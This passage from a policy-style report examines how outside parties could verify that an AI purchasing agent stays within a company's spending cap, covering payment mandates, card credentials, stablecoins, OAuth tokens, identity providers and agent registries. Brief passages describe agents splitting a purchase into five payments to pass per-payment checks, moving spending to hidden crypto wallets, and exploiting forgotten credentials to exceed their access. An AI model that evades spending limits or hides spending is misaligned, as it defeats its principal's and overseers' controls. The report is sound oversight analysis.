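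Anyone who has all the checkout and payment records can easily join them, because the payment mandate uses the hash of the order as its transaction number. AP2 describes doing this in disputes, where the merchant or agent supplies the checkout records and the credential provider, network or processor supplies the payment records. But AP2 doesn't specify how long anyone must keep the records or how to retrieve them. A regulator that wants to examine last year's purchases would need a separate legal or contractual basis for keeping and retrieving them.

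Records of failed payments can also be useful. When a credential provider rejects a mandate, it must return a receipt with an error code. Twenty rejected attempts to pay $1,400 would show that the agent had tried to exceed Calder's cap and that the cap had held. The receipt goes to the agent, however, so an outsider would need the credential provider to keep a copy.

### What the protocol hides

AP2 deliberately limits disclosure, because a full list of constraints would reveal a lot about the user's plans. It uses selective disclosure, which replaces entries in a signed record with salted hashes that nobody can turn back into the original text by guessing. The agent reveals only the entries that a particular check requires. If Calder did approve a list of twelve suppliers, each could confirm that it was on the list without seeing its competitors. The trusted surface may also add decoy hashes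 so that nobody can count the entries.

This is sensible for shoppers and for companies that negotiate with suppliers, but it makes it harder to judge how broad an agent's authority is. A credential provider can establish that one payment was within the limits, but it can't tell from the same record whether the agent could have paid one other supplier or five hundred. An outsider who needs the full list has to get it from Calder or the company that runs the agent, the two parties whose word the outsider wanted to avoid relying on.

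Payment records contain even less evidence of sub-delegation. According to AP2, agents could in principle pass mandates to one another, but the current specification doesn't cover this. An open mandate is tied to the agent's key, so a helper using that key would look the same as the agent, as with any shared credential. Separate keys wouldn't prove that there were separate agents, because one agent can hold two keys. Mandates therefore can't be used to check compliance with part 4 of Calder's cap, which bans extra agents.

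The most serious gap is that one company may play several of the five roles, or all of them. In the documentation's realistic examples, the supplier of the shopping agent may also run the trusted surface and the credential provider, and a merchant may process its own payments. In that arrangement, the company that asks for the user's approval also checks the payment against it. A merchant's copy of the checkout mandate might be the only evidence outside the company's control, and if the company sells its own goods through its own agent, it controls that copy too. A card payment would still reach an issuer, which would have the amount and the payee but possibly no mandate.

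A checker therefore needs to know who played each role before giving any weight to a valid mandate. For Calder, a good arrangement would be for an outside bank to act as credential provider and an outside wallet as trusted surface. If Calder's own software filled both roles, the mandate would be a signed internal record.

### Agent credentials from the card networks

The card networks identify the agent and limit what its payment credential can do. Merchants have reason to want this because, according to Mastercard, they have difficulty telling a legitimate agent from a malicious bot and knowing whether the consumer authorized the purchase and whether the agent followed its instructions.

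Mastercard's program for agent payments, Agent Pay, registers agents before they transact. In March 2026 the company added Verifiable Intent, which PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions* describes as a tamper-resistant record that links the consumer's identity, the instructions and the outcome of the transaction. Mastercard developed it with Google, and it can work with or without AP2. Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, says AP2 defines how users express and delegate their consent, while Verifiable Intent defines how others verify it afterwards. Verifiable Intent also uses selective disclosure, so the merchant and the issuer get different views of the same authorization. The Paypers' *Mastercard introduces Verifiable Intent co-developed with Google* adds that merchants should learn enough about an autonomous purchase to decide whether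 to ask for further confirmation.

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol focuses on the merchant's website, where the agent signs its requests and the merchant checks the signature to tell a Visa-approved agent from an ordinary bot. This helps with the second of the five conditions for an outside check, recognizing the action as an agent's. It does much less for the fourth, because an approved agent can still exceed what its user allowed.

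In September 2026, Visa, Mastercard and the payment company Ant International began working on common standards for identifying agents. The Straits Times' *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on AI agent trust framework* (2026) reported that the framework should help networks and digital wallets recognize trusted agents while each company keeps its own risk controls. Two networks might therefore recognize the same agent but apply different limits to it.

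EMVCo released a draft on shared limits the same month. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of a consumer who allows an agent to spend $300 a month on groceries. The first three purchases stay within the limit, but the fourth takes the total over $300, even though the card is still valid and the shop has done nothing wrong. EMVCo's proposed Intent Services would let participants register a consumer's authorization and look up its current state before, during and after a transaction. If the $300 limit covered purchases through several wallets, each wallet could check the same running total. The draft was open for comment until September 30, and adoption is voluntary.

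As of late 2026, most payment records probably do not contain this information. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reported in October that merchants, issuers and networks did not routinely exchange information about what a consumer had authorized. It cited a survey in which 56% of consumers would let agents search for and compare products, but only 37% would let them authorize payments. AP2's sample programs use mock payment providers, according to its documentation, which describes truly agent-driven transactions as coming "in the near future".

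Calder faces a further difficulty because it is a business and EMVCo's work centers on consumers. Business payments are becoming important to card networks too. PYMNTS's *Card Networks Use B2B Payments to Write the Rules for Agentic Commerce* (2026) argues that the most valuable position in business payments is shifting to whoever decides what payment software may do.

### An agent with an ordinary company card

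An agent can buy things today without a mandate. Calder could store a company card number in the agent's software, and the agent could type it into a supplier's website as an employee would. The supplier would receive a normal online order and the bank a normal card charge, so neither would have reason to think an agent was involved or hold evidence of whether anyone had approved the purchase. If an employee used the same card, the bank couldn't tell the employee's purchases from the agent's.

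Calder can fix much of this without any new protocol by giving the agent a card that nobody else uses. The card number then identifies the agent, at least to the bank. If the bank limits the card to $1,000 per transaction and $10,000 a month, it keeps one running total across all suppliers and resets it each month. For part 2 of the cap, this total is better evidence than an AP2 mandate, whose budget covers only that mandate. It also doesn't depend on the agent's software reporting that an agent is present.

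The dedicated card, like any card limit, has the drawback that a manager must place the larger orders personally. It also doesn't show whether the agent can use the other cards in the company's account. A regulator could ask the bank for a list of every card issued to Calder, but the bank wouldn't know which ones Calder had stored in the agent's software.

### One order in five payments

Calder needs a laboratory freezer that costs $5,000. Its agent has an open payment mandate with a maximum of $1,000 per payment and a budget of $10,000, which it may use on demand. The supplier agrees to issue five invoices for $1,000 each, and the agent pays them within an hour.

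Every check passes. Each payment is within the amount range, and the running total rises from $1,000 to $5,000, well inside the budget. The agent may not have been trying to evade anything. It had to buy a freezer, the payment tool rejected a single payment of $5,000, and five smaller payments went through.

The agent has nevertheless broken part 1 of Calder's cap, which counts everything paid to one payee in one day as a single payment. The bank statement alone shows this. For the five payments *x*₁ to *x*₅, the mandate requires each *xᵢ* ≤ $1,000, while the cap requires *x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*₅ ≤ $1,000, and the total is five times that limit.

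The supplier is best placed to notice because it knows that it sold one freezer, but it wants the sale and has no copy of Calder's cap. The credential provider doesn't have the order details, but it sees five payments to one payee in an hour and already has to track them for the budget. AP2 allows but doesn't require it to add them up by payee. The issuer has the same five entries on its statement.

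If the agent had paid on five different days, Calder would technically have stayed within its cap, and neither the bank nor the credential provider could have known that the payments were connected. If the agent had used five resellers, no supplier could have seen the connection either. Only the invoices or Calder's purchasing records would show that the payments were for one freezer. A longer counting period would catch more of these cases, but it would also flag a laboratory that buys gloves every morning.

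### Two mandates of $10,000

In March Calder opens an account with a second credential provider, perhaps because some suppliers accept only that one. The finance manager approves a $10,000 mandate there, forgetting that the agent still has one for the same amount with the first provider. By the end of the month the agent has spent $9,800 under one mandate and $9,700 under the other, always in payments below $1,000 and never twice to the same payee in a day.

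Both providers have checked every payment correctly, and each would truthfully report that the agent stayed within its budget. But the payments total $19,500, nearly twice what part 2 of the cap allows. Calder had already broken part 6 when it signed the second mandate, which raised the agent's total authority to $20,000. Someone who could see both mandates would have found that breach before the agent spent anything.

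Whether anyone outside Calder could see both mandates depends mostly on the accounts behind them. If both draw on cards from the same bank, that bank's statements show all $19,500. If the cards come from two banks but use the same network, the network has processed every payment but would need to link the two cards to Calder. If the cards also use different networks, no single company in the card system has the total.

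| Party | Five payments for one freezer | Two mandates with two providers |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Knows that it sold one item, but not what the cap is | Sees only its own sales |
| Credential provider | Can notice if it totals payments by payee and day | Sees its own mandate, which looks compliant |
| Card issuer | Can notice from the statement | Can notice only if it issued both cards |
| Card network | Can notice if it looks for the pattern | Can notice only if both cards use the network and it links them to Calder |
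| Company that runs the agent | Has the order and all five payments | Has both mandates |
| Auditor with Calder's full accounts | Can notice | Can notice |

The company that runs the agent is well placed to see its authority in both cases. AP2 recommends that the company give users a way to manage their active mandates, which might have reminded the finance manager about the first one. If Calder runs the agent itself, though, the list of mandates is another internal record.

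EMVCo's Intent Services might not solve the problem either. As drafted, the service would follow a consumer's authorization across the companies that act on it. This would help if an agent presented a single mandate to two providers that each kept their own count. Under AP2, agents should not present overlapping mandates and providers can reject them, but a provider can reject only an overlap it can see. Two separate mandates would appear in the shared service as two entries, each below its limit, and the combined total would be known only if somebody added up all the entries for the same principal. Doing so requires a common way to identify Calder, which registries of agents could provide.

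### Stablecoins and payments between machines

Agents can also pay without a bank or card network by using stablecoins. A stablecoin is a digital token on a blockchain, a ledger shared among many computers, and its issuer tries to keep it worth a fixed amount, usually one US dollar. The x402 protocol, named after the web's "402 Payment Required" status code, lets software pay for web services with these tokens. The agent requests data, the server replies with a price and a payment address, the agent signs a payment and repeats the request, and the server delivers the data. Nobody needs to open an account or enter a card number, so the method suits purchases worth a few cents.

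The Machine Payments Protocol (MPP), from the payment company Stripe and the blockchain company Tempo, follows a similar sequence. It can also use cards, so a checker who knows only that an agent used this protocol still has to find out whether to look at bank or blockchain records. In AP2's documents, MPP instead stands for "merchant payment processor". Checkers will probably have to monitor more than one standard, since PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) predicts that no one protocol will win.

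Suppose Calder's agent buys chemical safety data through x402 at two cents a lookup and makes 40,000 lookups in a month, for $800 in total. If each payment settles on a public blockchain, anyone can see the amount, the time, and the sending and receiving addresses. These records are far more open than a bank's, and an auditor can add up the payments without a court order or Calder's cooperation.

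But the address may not be publicly linked to Calder. Anyone, including an agent with the right software, can create another address in seconds at no cost. If Calder discloses its agent's address, a checker can verify every payment from it but can't rule out that the agent has a second wallet. Some companies may also settle many small purchases in one transfer, in which case the ledger shows only the total.

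The signature on a blockchain transfer shows that it was signed with the right key, but not that a person approved it. Mandates could add evidence of approval. AP2 is meant to work with any means of payment, and its documentation includes a sample human-not-present purchase through x402. But a seller who accepts x402 payments without AP2 has no mandate to check.

Bank records help with hidden wallets because they can show money going in. In a given month, the agent can spend at most *B* + *T* + *R* from a wallet, where *B* is the wallet's balance at the start of the month, *T* is what Calder transfers into it from its bank, and *R* is what it receives from other sources. Calder's bank can see *T*, usually as a payment to an exchange that sells stablecoins, even if nobody knows the wallet's address. A drafter could therefore count each of these payments towards the $10,000 as soon as the money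 leaves the bank. An employee's approval of a $2,000 transfer to the wallet should not count as approval of what the agent buys with it, for the same reason that a signed budget does not.

This method works as long as *R* is zero. An agent that earns stablecoins, for example by selling its services, could spend money that had never been in Calder's bank account.

### Could strict limits push agents to cryptocurrency?

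Hadfield and colleagues worry that malicious people may tell AI systems to accumulate as much money as possible, and that rogue agents might one day do so unprompted. In their view, the new payment protocols mostly standardize how agents carry out transactions and do not address that danger. Governments could restrict agents' access to payment systems, limit their transactions or freeze suspicious accounts. But an agent shut out of ordinary finance could turn to cryptocurrency, where it would face few barriers to entry and nobody could reverse its transactions. It might earn money in the informal economy and keep it in hidden wallets.

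If they are right, a strict cap at the banks could make it harder for an outside checker to see what an agent spends. Calder's agent might spend $3,000 through a card that the checker can examine, or $1,000 through the card and $2,000 through a wallet that the checker doesn't know about. The bank's records would look better in the second case because they would show only $1,000 of spending.

Hadfield and colleagues give no data on how often agents switch to cryptocurrency, and the size of the effect probably depends on what the agent is buying. A supplier of gloves and glassware is likely to want a card or bank transfer, and Calder's accountants need an invoice. An agent that buys data or computing from other software has many more chances to pay by stablecoin. Either agent would need a funded wallet, so the simplest protection for an honest company is to give the agent no wallet and to count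 transfers to exchanges as spending. This does little against a company that wants to hide its agent's spending, or an agent that earns its own money.

They propose changing how the models behave. AI companies could train agents to use only regulated currencies, or to refuse to deal in cryptocurrencies unless a human explicitly tells them to. They would start with this rather than extend know-your-customer checks across the economy, which they consider onerous and hard to apply uniformly. Training would affect every wallet an agent might use, including ones nobody has found. It would probably also prevent ordinary cases in which an agent hits a card limit and looks for another way to pay.

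It would be less effective against the people who worry Hadfield and colleagues most. Someone who wants an agent to amass money in secret can explicitly instruct it to use cryptocurrency, and the exception would then permit what the rule was supposed to prevent. People can also retrain models whose weights are public. AP2's designers expect an attacker to be able to take over any agent with well-placed text, so they would not accept a model's training as a payment control. They put the limit in code that the model can't change.

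Training and outside checks could still support each other. "Explicit human instruction" given in a chat window leaves no record for an outsider to examine. If AI companies trained their agents to use a wallet only with a signed payment mandate, and sellers refused stablecoin payments that arrived without one, sellers would have a record of the instruction. An agent with altered training would then have to find a seller that accepted payment without a mandate.

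## Reading an agent's authority from identity systems and access credentials

Mandates cover payments, but much of what Calder's purchasing agent does involves no payment. It checks stock levels, reads catalogs, and places orders with suppliers that invoice later. Each step requires access to a system, and an identity provider usually controls that access. The provider's records can therefore contain evidence about the agent's authority that a bank doesn't have.

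### How software gets access

The identity provider authenticates the agent, usually by checking that it holds a secret key that Calder registered for it. The provider then looks up what Calder's administrators have allowed the agent to do and issues an access token. The agent attaches the token to its requests, and the receiving service checks the token before acting on them.

Many web services handle tokens using the OAuth standard. A companion standard, OpenID Connect, adds information about who logged in. Agents often use OAuth because the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to tools, relies on it.

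Besides its scope, a token has an expiry time and an audience, which is the service that should accept it. Calder's payroll system should refuse a token whose audience is a glassware supplier, even if the signature is genuine. Otherwise a dishonest supplier could reuse the agent's token to get into payroll.

Suppose the purchasing manager asks the agent to reorder beakers from a supplier that invoices Calder monthly. The agent gets this token, with the times written out for readability:

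| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` (issuer) | Calder's account at the identity provider | Who issued and signed the token |
| `sub` (subject) | The purchasing manager's employee number | The person whose authority the agent is using |
| `act` (actor) | `purchasing-agent` | The software that makes the request |
| `aud` (audience) | The glassware supplier's order system | The service that should accept the token |
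| `scope` | `catalog.read orders.create` | The agent may read the catalog and place orders |
| `iat` (issued at) | March 3, 9:00 | When the token's life began |
| `exp` (expiry) | March 3, 9:15 | When the supplier should start refusing it |
| `jti` (token number) | `58213` | A unique number for finding this token in different logs |

Anyone who holds the token can usually read these fields, but changing any of them invalidates the provider's signature. If the supplier logs them, it has a record of which agent placed the order and whose authority it used, information that an ordinary card payment would not have included.

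The token shows much less about the limits in Calder's cap. The scope `orders.create` has no amount, so it permits an order for one beaker or for five thousand. No field records whether the manager approved this order. Providers can add the manager's last login time, but a login at 8:02 shows only that the manager was at work that morning.

### Tokens that name a person and an agent

Calder's agent got its token through token exchange, an extension of OAuth that the Internet Engineering Task Force published as a standard in 2020. The agent sent the provider a token from the manager's login and a token of its own, and asked for a new one that the supplier would accept. The provider checked that Calder's rules let this agent act for this manager, then issued a token with the manager as subject and the agent as actor.

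The agent can leave its own token out of this exchange and send only the manager's. The provider can then issue a token that names only the manager, which the standard calls impersonation, and the supplier would record the order as the manager's. An `act` field is therefore good evidence that software placed an order, but software may also have placed orders that lack the field.

The standard also allows one `act` field inside another. If the purchasing agent passes the order to a shipping agent, the new token can list both. The supplier bases its access decision on the subject and the current actor, and treats the earlier actors as background information. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) conclude in *AI Identity* that OAuth handles one step of delegation well but that there is no deployed standard for verifying longer chains. Each step is supposed to keep or narrow the scope, as in Racioppi's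 design, but a supplier at the end of the chain can't confirm that every step did.

Tobin South and colleagues propose a fuller record in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025). They extend OAuth and OpenID Connect so a service can check three linked tokens. One identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and a delegation token refers to both and limits what the agent may do. They also want software to translate plain-language instructions into structured permissions that people can audit, since a manager is more likely to write "restock the usual glassware" than `orders.create`.

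Calder could use delegation tokens to record approvals. For each order above $1,000, the provider would ask the manager to confirm, then issue a delegation that covers only that order and expires after fifteen minutes. The provider's log would then be close to a record of individual approvals. But software can also issue delegations automatically under a consent the manager gave months ago, so a checker would have to know which method Calder used.

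### Accounts for running programs and for agents

The agent has to prove its identity to the provider before it can get any of these tokens. Developers often store a permanent password for this in the agent's files, where somebody can steal it. SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, avoids this by giving cryptographic identities to workloads, which are running programs. SPIRE, software that implements the framework, checks properties of the running program before it issues a short-lived credential.

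According to Otsuka and colleagues, such a credential shows which program made a request but does not guarantee what the program will do next. If a prompt injection takes over Calder's agent, the agent still has a valid workload credential. Workload credentials are also a poor way to count agents, because one agent configuration may run as thousands of workloads at once. A checker who found forty workload credentials at Calder couldn't conclude that the agent had broken part 4 of the cap by creating other agents. Companies also often run the issuing service themselves, in which case its log is an internal record.

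Entra Agent ID, part of Microsoft's identity service for businesses, gives an agent its own identity in the company's directory, separate from the employees' accounts. An administrator can restrict or disable the agent without affecting anyone else. The agent also has a sponsor, a person who is accountable for why it exists and whether it should keep its access. The agent's owner is a separate role that covers the technical side.

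A checker who finds a suspicious order can use the sponsor's name to find someone to question. Part 5 of Calder's cap requires a named employee to confirm each payment above the limit, but the sponsor's name doesn't show that this happened, because a sponsor can do the job properly without knowing about any particular order.

*Law at the Speed of AI* lists Entra Agent ID among the tools that are improving agent identification, but points out that current protocols can establish only technical authorization, not who is legally responsible for the agent or whether someone validly granted its authority. If the sponsor had no power to make contracts for Calder, the directory would not show it.

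A checker who works across several companies will also encounter different formats. Otsuka and colleagues found that products for issuing and verifying agent identities use incompatible credentials and define delegation differently.

### NIST's project on agent identity

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) proposes a project for the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The center would build examples that apply existing standards, including OAuth, OpenID Connect and SPIFFE, to AI agents. The project would explore how access systems can tell agents from people, how to link an agent to a specific user, and how to log an agent's actions under its own identity. It would also trace the prompts and data that influenced an action.

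This concept paper, which consists largely of questions, asks how an agent could prove its authority to perform a specific action, and how to limit an agent to the access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will do. It also asks how to bind an agent's identity to a person's when a human must approve its actions, and how to trace those actions back to the human's authorization in logs that nobody can alter. An outside checker needs all of these answers, but shouldn't assume that a company's ordinary logs provide them, since the agency was still asking in 2026.

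The project is of limited use to outsiders. Its first phase covers agents that companies deploy in their own systems and leaves external agents from untrusted sources for possible later work, so a supplier that receives orders from strangers' agents would get little from this phase. The planned practice guide would be voluntary, so it would not oblige Calder to keep a log or give anyone a right to read one.

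Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, reports more than 600 formal responses. Industry groups also sent NIST advice on agent security more generally. Kotz, writing for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, reports that two coalitions asked for durable logging and a clear distinction between what a human intended and what an agent did. The OpenID Foundation, in *OIDF responds to NIST on AI agent security*, warns that teams will cut corners if security requirements are too burdensome, and asks NIST to point companies towards emerging standards instead of imposing mandates. The two requests can conflict, because the detailed logs that help investigators are a burden to keep.

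NIST has since published two blog posts and a set of guidelines, but not the practice guide. In August it released *Back to the Future*, a post on common mistakes drawn partly from the public comments. The second post in the series, Booth's (2026) *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, followed in October. In September NIST (2026) finalized guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. According to Jadhav's (2026) *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*, the guidelines advise government agencies and cloud providers on issuing, verifying and revoking tokens.

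By November, NCCoE had released a summary of the comments and was still soliciting more, but it had not yet published a draft project description. The project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, uses "SI", for "super intelligence", where the concept paper used "AI".

### Grants, scopes, lifetimes and revocations

An identity provider can usually show which services Calder connected to the agent, who approved each connection, what scopes it carries, when the provider issued tokens and when somebody revoked access. It is the best source so far for part 6 of Calder's cap, which bars Calder from giving the agent any credential that would let it exceed the other limits.

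If the beaker token includes `orders.create` and the supplier invoices monthly, the agent could order a $5,000 freezer without using a card. When the invoice arrived, an employee would confirm the payment, as part 5 requires, and the bank would record an approved $5,000 payment. But the agent would have made the decision to buy alone, and Calder would already owe the money by the time the employee saw the amount.

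This is a loophole in Calder's cap, which limits payments but not orders. Calder could close it by counting each order as a payment when the agent places it. A checker could never have found the problem in the bank's records, but one who read the scope and knew that the supplier sold on account could have spotted it before the agent ordered anything.

Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension that NIST mentions, would also help by letting software ask for more specific permissions than a fixed scope name allows. Calder's agent could request authority for one order, from one supplier, for at most $900. If the provider recorded that figure and the supplier enforced it, a checker could compare it directly with the cap. But both companies would have to support the extension.

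An access token's expiry time may not show how long an agent's authority lasts. The beaker token expires after fifteen minutes, but many services also give software a refresh token, which it can exchange for a new access token without involving the person again. With a refresh token, the agent could keep renewing its access all year. To find out how long the authority lasts, a checker has to look at the underlying grant and any refresh tokens.

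Revocation may take effect late, because a service can often verify a token with the provider's public key, without contacting the provider. The service may then keep accepting the token until it expires. If Calder's administrator revokes the agent's access at 9:05 and the token expires at 9:15, the supplier may accept orders from the agent for another ten minutes. An order from 9:08 doesn't by itself show that the agent broke into the supplier's system.

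The same shortcut leaves a gap in the provider's log. If the supplier verifies tokens itself, the provider knows it issued token 58213 but has no record of what the agent did with it. The agent might have placed one order or two hundred in those fifteen minutes, and only the supplier would know. Some services ask the provider about each token they receive, which allows prompt revocation and gives the provider some record of use. Even then, the provider may learn only that someone presented the token, not what the agent bought.

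A scope also doesn't show whether anyone reviews its use. Suppose two distributors each give an agent `orders.create`. One requires a manager to confirm each order in its purchasing software before it goes to the supplier, and the other requires no confirmation. The identity provider's records could be identical for both.

### Borrowed logins and broad permissions

All of this assumes that the agent has its own identity. In *Back to the Future*, NIST says people commonly give agents their personal and company logins. An agent that uses the manager's login looks like the manager to both the provider and the supplier. A burst of orders at three in the morning might suggest software was involved, but neither company could be sure.

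An agent that runs on an employee's computer creates a similar problem when it uses the employee's account, because it can do whatever the employee can. Some agents can ask their user for more information in the middle of a task. The Model Context Protocol warns against using this feature to collect sensitive information, because an agent that obtains a password this way can impersonate the user from then on.

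Developers also give agents API keys, fixed codes that let software use a service. NIST points out that a key doesn't prove who is using it and typically gives broad access. Ordinary access tokens share part of this weakness, since anyone who steals one can use it until it expires. An extension called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession reduces the risk by requiring the sender to prove it holds a matching private key. Without such a safeguard, a log entry for `purchasing-agent` shows only that somebody had the agent's token.

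Separate identities for agents still seem to be uncommon. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures of 21.9% for organizations that treat agents as independent identities and 45.6% for those that run them on shared API keys. These match the results of a survey of more than 900 executives and technical staff by Gravitee, which sells software for managing such access. Gravitee has a commercial interest in making the problem look large, so the exact percentages deserve some caution, though NIST's account of the public comments is consistent with the overall pattern.

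An agent with its own identity may still have far too much access. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes agents deployed to check the identities of applicants for a consumer credit product. The company's access system had no procedure for limiting a credential to one agent's task, so the agents ended up on service accounts (accounts for software) with permissions that far exceeded what any single task required. Access reviews then found permissions that nobody could justify, because the system assumed that each account belonged to an employee with defined job duties. This is one deployment described by the people who built it, but the cause they identify probably exists wherever a company manages access by job role.

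They also had tool-call logs that they couldn't trace to the decisions about individual applicants. A provider could have the same difficulty with Calder's agent. If the agent handled thirty purchases with one token, the log would show a valid token and all the activity, but not which step belonged to which purchase. NIST mentions Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development, which would carry the authorization for one transaction through every agent and service that handles it.

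The permissions listed for an agent also don't set a firm upper limit on what it can do. NIST warns that even an agent with strictly limited access may exploit a vulnerability or find a forgotten credential that gives it more access. The provider's record of the agent's own scopes would then be accurate, but the checker would still underestimate what the agent can do.

### Is a hosted identity provider a third party?

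A hosted identity provider counts as a checkpoint because another company runs it and the agent's logins must pass through it. The provider's log is harder for an agent to tamper with because it is kept at another company. An administrator at Calder who regretted giving the agent a broad scope could remove that scope, but the provider would normally have a record of the change.

The provider is much less independent in deciding what the agent may do. Calder registers the agent, names its sponsor and sets its permissions. If Calder gives the agent access to everything, the provider will issue tokens for everything, as its service is designed to do. A bank has money at stake and legal duties of its own, so it may refuse a payment that its customer wants. An identity provider might block a login that looks stolen, but it has little reason to question a permission that its customer deliberately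 set.

Calder also influences what the provider can know, because Calder decides which services to connect and which accounts to create, and its subscription and settings usually affect how long the provider keeps the logs. The provider holds those logs on Calder's behalf, and their contract will normally prevent the provider from showing them to outsiders.

The provider's records are therefore good evidence of what Calder configured and when, and of which tokens the provider issued, but weaker evidence of facts that Calder merely typed in. An entry that names an employee as the agent's sponsor shows only that somebody at Calder entered that name, and the employee may never have heard of the agent. The records of the supplier that the agent logs in to are often more independent, because the supplier keeps its own record of the tokens it accepted and the orders that followed, and Calder's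 administrators have no control over it.

Calder could give an outside auditor a read-only account with the identity provider, so that the auditor could see the grants and surviving logs directly and would not have to trust an export that Calder had prepared. The account would cover only that provider. Calder might have an account with another, or a supplier might have issued the agent a key directly, which would let the agent place orders without contacting the identity provider.

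## Tracing an action to an agent and its principal

By the end of March, Calder's purchasing agent has left records with six outside organizations, each of which identifies it differently. The bank has a card number, the two credential providers have a public key each, and the identity provider has `purchasing-agent`. The glassware supplier has a customer account, and the seller of chemical safety data has a wallet address. Someone with all six organizations' records couldn't add up the month's spending without knowing that the identifiers belong to one agent, or at least to one company. The $19,500 the agent spent under two mandates looks compliant until someone makes that connection.

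Existing credentials don't help much in tracing an action to a particular agent. Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) point out in *IDs for AI Systems* that access tokens usually identify a user or device to one service, so nobody can use them to follow an AI system from one service to the next. A user account separates one customer's activity from another's, but it doesn't separate two agents that work for the same customer. A service could ask the software to send its name, but an attacker could send the same name.

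### An identifier for each instance

Chan and colleagues propose identifiers for instances of AI systems, where an instance is roughly one user's continuous session, such as a single chat with ChatGPT. They chose this unit because two sessions with the same model can behave very differently, for example if an attacker has hijacked one of them. They compare the identifier to an aircraft's tail number, which identifies one plane and can be used to look up its maintenance history.

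The identifier is a short code, with one part for the AI system and one for the instance. It has attributes attached or linked to it, meaning any information that could help someone decide how to deal with the instance. Chan and colleagues tentatively suggest starting with three: the system's published documentation, a database of past incidents, and the identifiers of any instances that created this one or that it created.

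None of these attributes shows how much Calder's agent may spend, although the definition is broad enough to include a spending limit. A monthly limit would also be hard to apply because each session has its own identifier. If the agent starts a new session every working day, it will have 22 identifiers in March, and they must be linked before anyone can apply the limit. An attribute that names the user would link them, but Chan and colleagues think it may be appropriate only in high-stakes settings.

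The deployer, the organization that runs the AI system for its users, would issue the identifier because it can usually see when a new session starts. A supplier that receives an identifier has to know that nobody altered it, that the deployer issued it, and that it belongs to this instance and not to an impostor. Existing digital signatures and standards for labeling content can largely handle these checks. The supplier also has to trust the deployer, a problem that Chan and colleagues set aside. If Calder runs its own agent, Calder is the deployer, and a valid identifier could carry whatever attributes Calder chose.

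Deployers and users need a reason to use identifiers, and Chan and colleagues expect gatekeepers to provide much of it. A payment company could require an identifier for large transactions, which would help it turn away unreliable agents and investigate losses. Governments could require banks to do the same. Other services could limit visitors without an identifier to a speed that suits a person but is inconvenient for software. Encrypted web connections spread in a similar way, without a central enforcer, partly because browsers warned users about sites that lacked them.

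Payment companies have more leverage than most gatekeepers because an agent can switch to another catalog but can't buy gloves without paying. The card networks already register some agents, but registration with Mastercard doesn't help anyone read the logs of Calder's identity provider. Chan and colleagues recommend only limited experiments, aimed at large payments and services through which AI systems contact people. They would still let agents without identifiers use services.

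### The August 2026 workshop design

The system of agent identifiers reported by Hadfield and colleagues came out of a two-day workshop in August 2026, attended by 25 people from universities, AI companies, industry, and standards and regulatory bodies. It differs from the earlier proposal mainly in that an independent registry, not the deployer, holds the link between an agent and its principal.

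Calder would first register its purchasing agent and file an agent profile with the registry, which would then give the agent a pairwise pseudonymous identifier. In OpenID Connect, "pairwise" means that each service receives a different identifier for the same user, so two services can't match their records by comparing identifiers. The glove supplier and the data seller would likewise each have a different identifier for Calder's agent, and only the registry could tell that both belong to the same agent.

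The profile has four standard parts. A "bill of materials" lists the AI models behind the agent, the tests run on them and the company that provides the agent. Another part names the principal, and a third, on authorization, states what the agent may do and who approved it. The last covers whatever else the setting requires, such as a short description of the agent's goal. Calder could put its $1,000 daily limit per payee in the authorization part.

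Counterparties can ignore the identifier, confirm only that it exists, or, if the agent permits it, ask the registry for particular parts of the profile. A neutral third party can hold the most sensitive data in escrow, including the link to the principal, and release some or all of it through a legal process if the agent has caused harm.

| Party | What it asks the registry | What it learns | What it still doesn't know |
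|---|---|---|---|
| Glove supplier, for a $640 order | Whether the identifier exists | A registered principal is responsible for the agent | Calder's cap and the agent's other purchases |
| Data seller, paid in stablecoins | Whether the identifier exists | A registered principal stands behind the wallet | Who the principal is |
| Calder's bank, for a large transfer | What the agent may do, and who approved it | An agent is making the payment, and Calder has declared a limit for it | Whether a manager approved this payment, and what the agent spends elsewhere |
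| Investigator with a court order | Who the principal is, and the agent's other identifiers | Calder is responsible, and which records to ask for | How much the agent spent, until the counterparties produce those records |

Under this design, the supplier that split the freezer into five invoices could have looked up the $1,000 limit before issuing the second one. If it had, it could no longer claim not to know about the limit. But the check is optional, and the profile shows only the limit that Calder declared. The declaration is mainly useful to a checker because it is held outside the company and can be compared with the mandates and cards that Calder actually gave the agent.

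An investigator could use the registry to find both credential providers, ask each for its records and arrive at $19,500. However, the escrow might not open, because it requires harm and Calder's agent broke the cap without harming anyone. It spent Calder's own money on things Calder wanted. Escrow that opens only after harm suits accident investigations much better than routine checks of a cap, for which a regulator would need a separate right to the data or Calder's consent.

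### Copied, forked and merged agents

Unlike people, agents can be forked into different versions, cloned or merged. Hadfield and colleagues say an identifier system must handle these cases and track both the agents' ancestry and their authorizations, but they don't explain how.

Chan and colleagues propose rules for identifying sessions and agents that derive from earlier ones. A session that a user saves and later reloads keeps its identifier, because its history is still relevant. If a user splits a session into two branches, each branch gets a new identifier linked to the original. An agent assembled from several others also gets a new identifier, linked to those of its components. The deployer can apply these rules only to copies it can see. If a user pastes the contents of an old session into a new one, the deployer would have to compare users' inputs to detect it, which is far more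 invasive.

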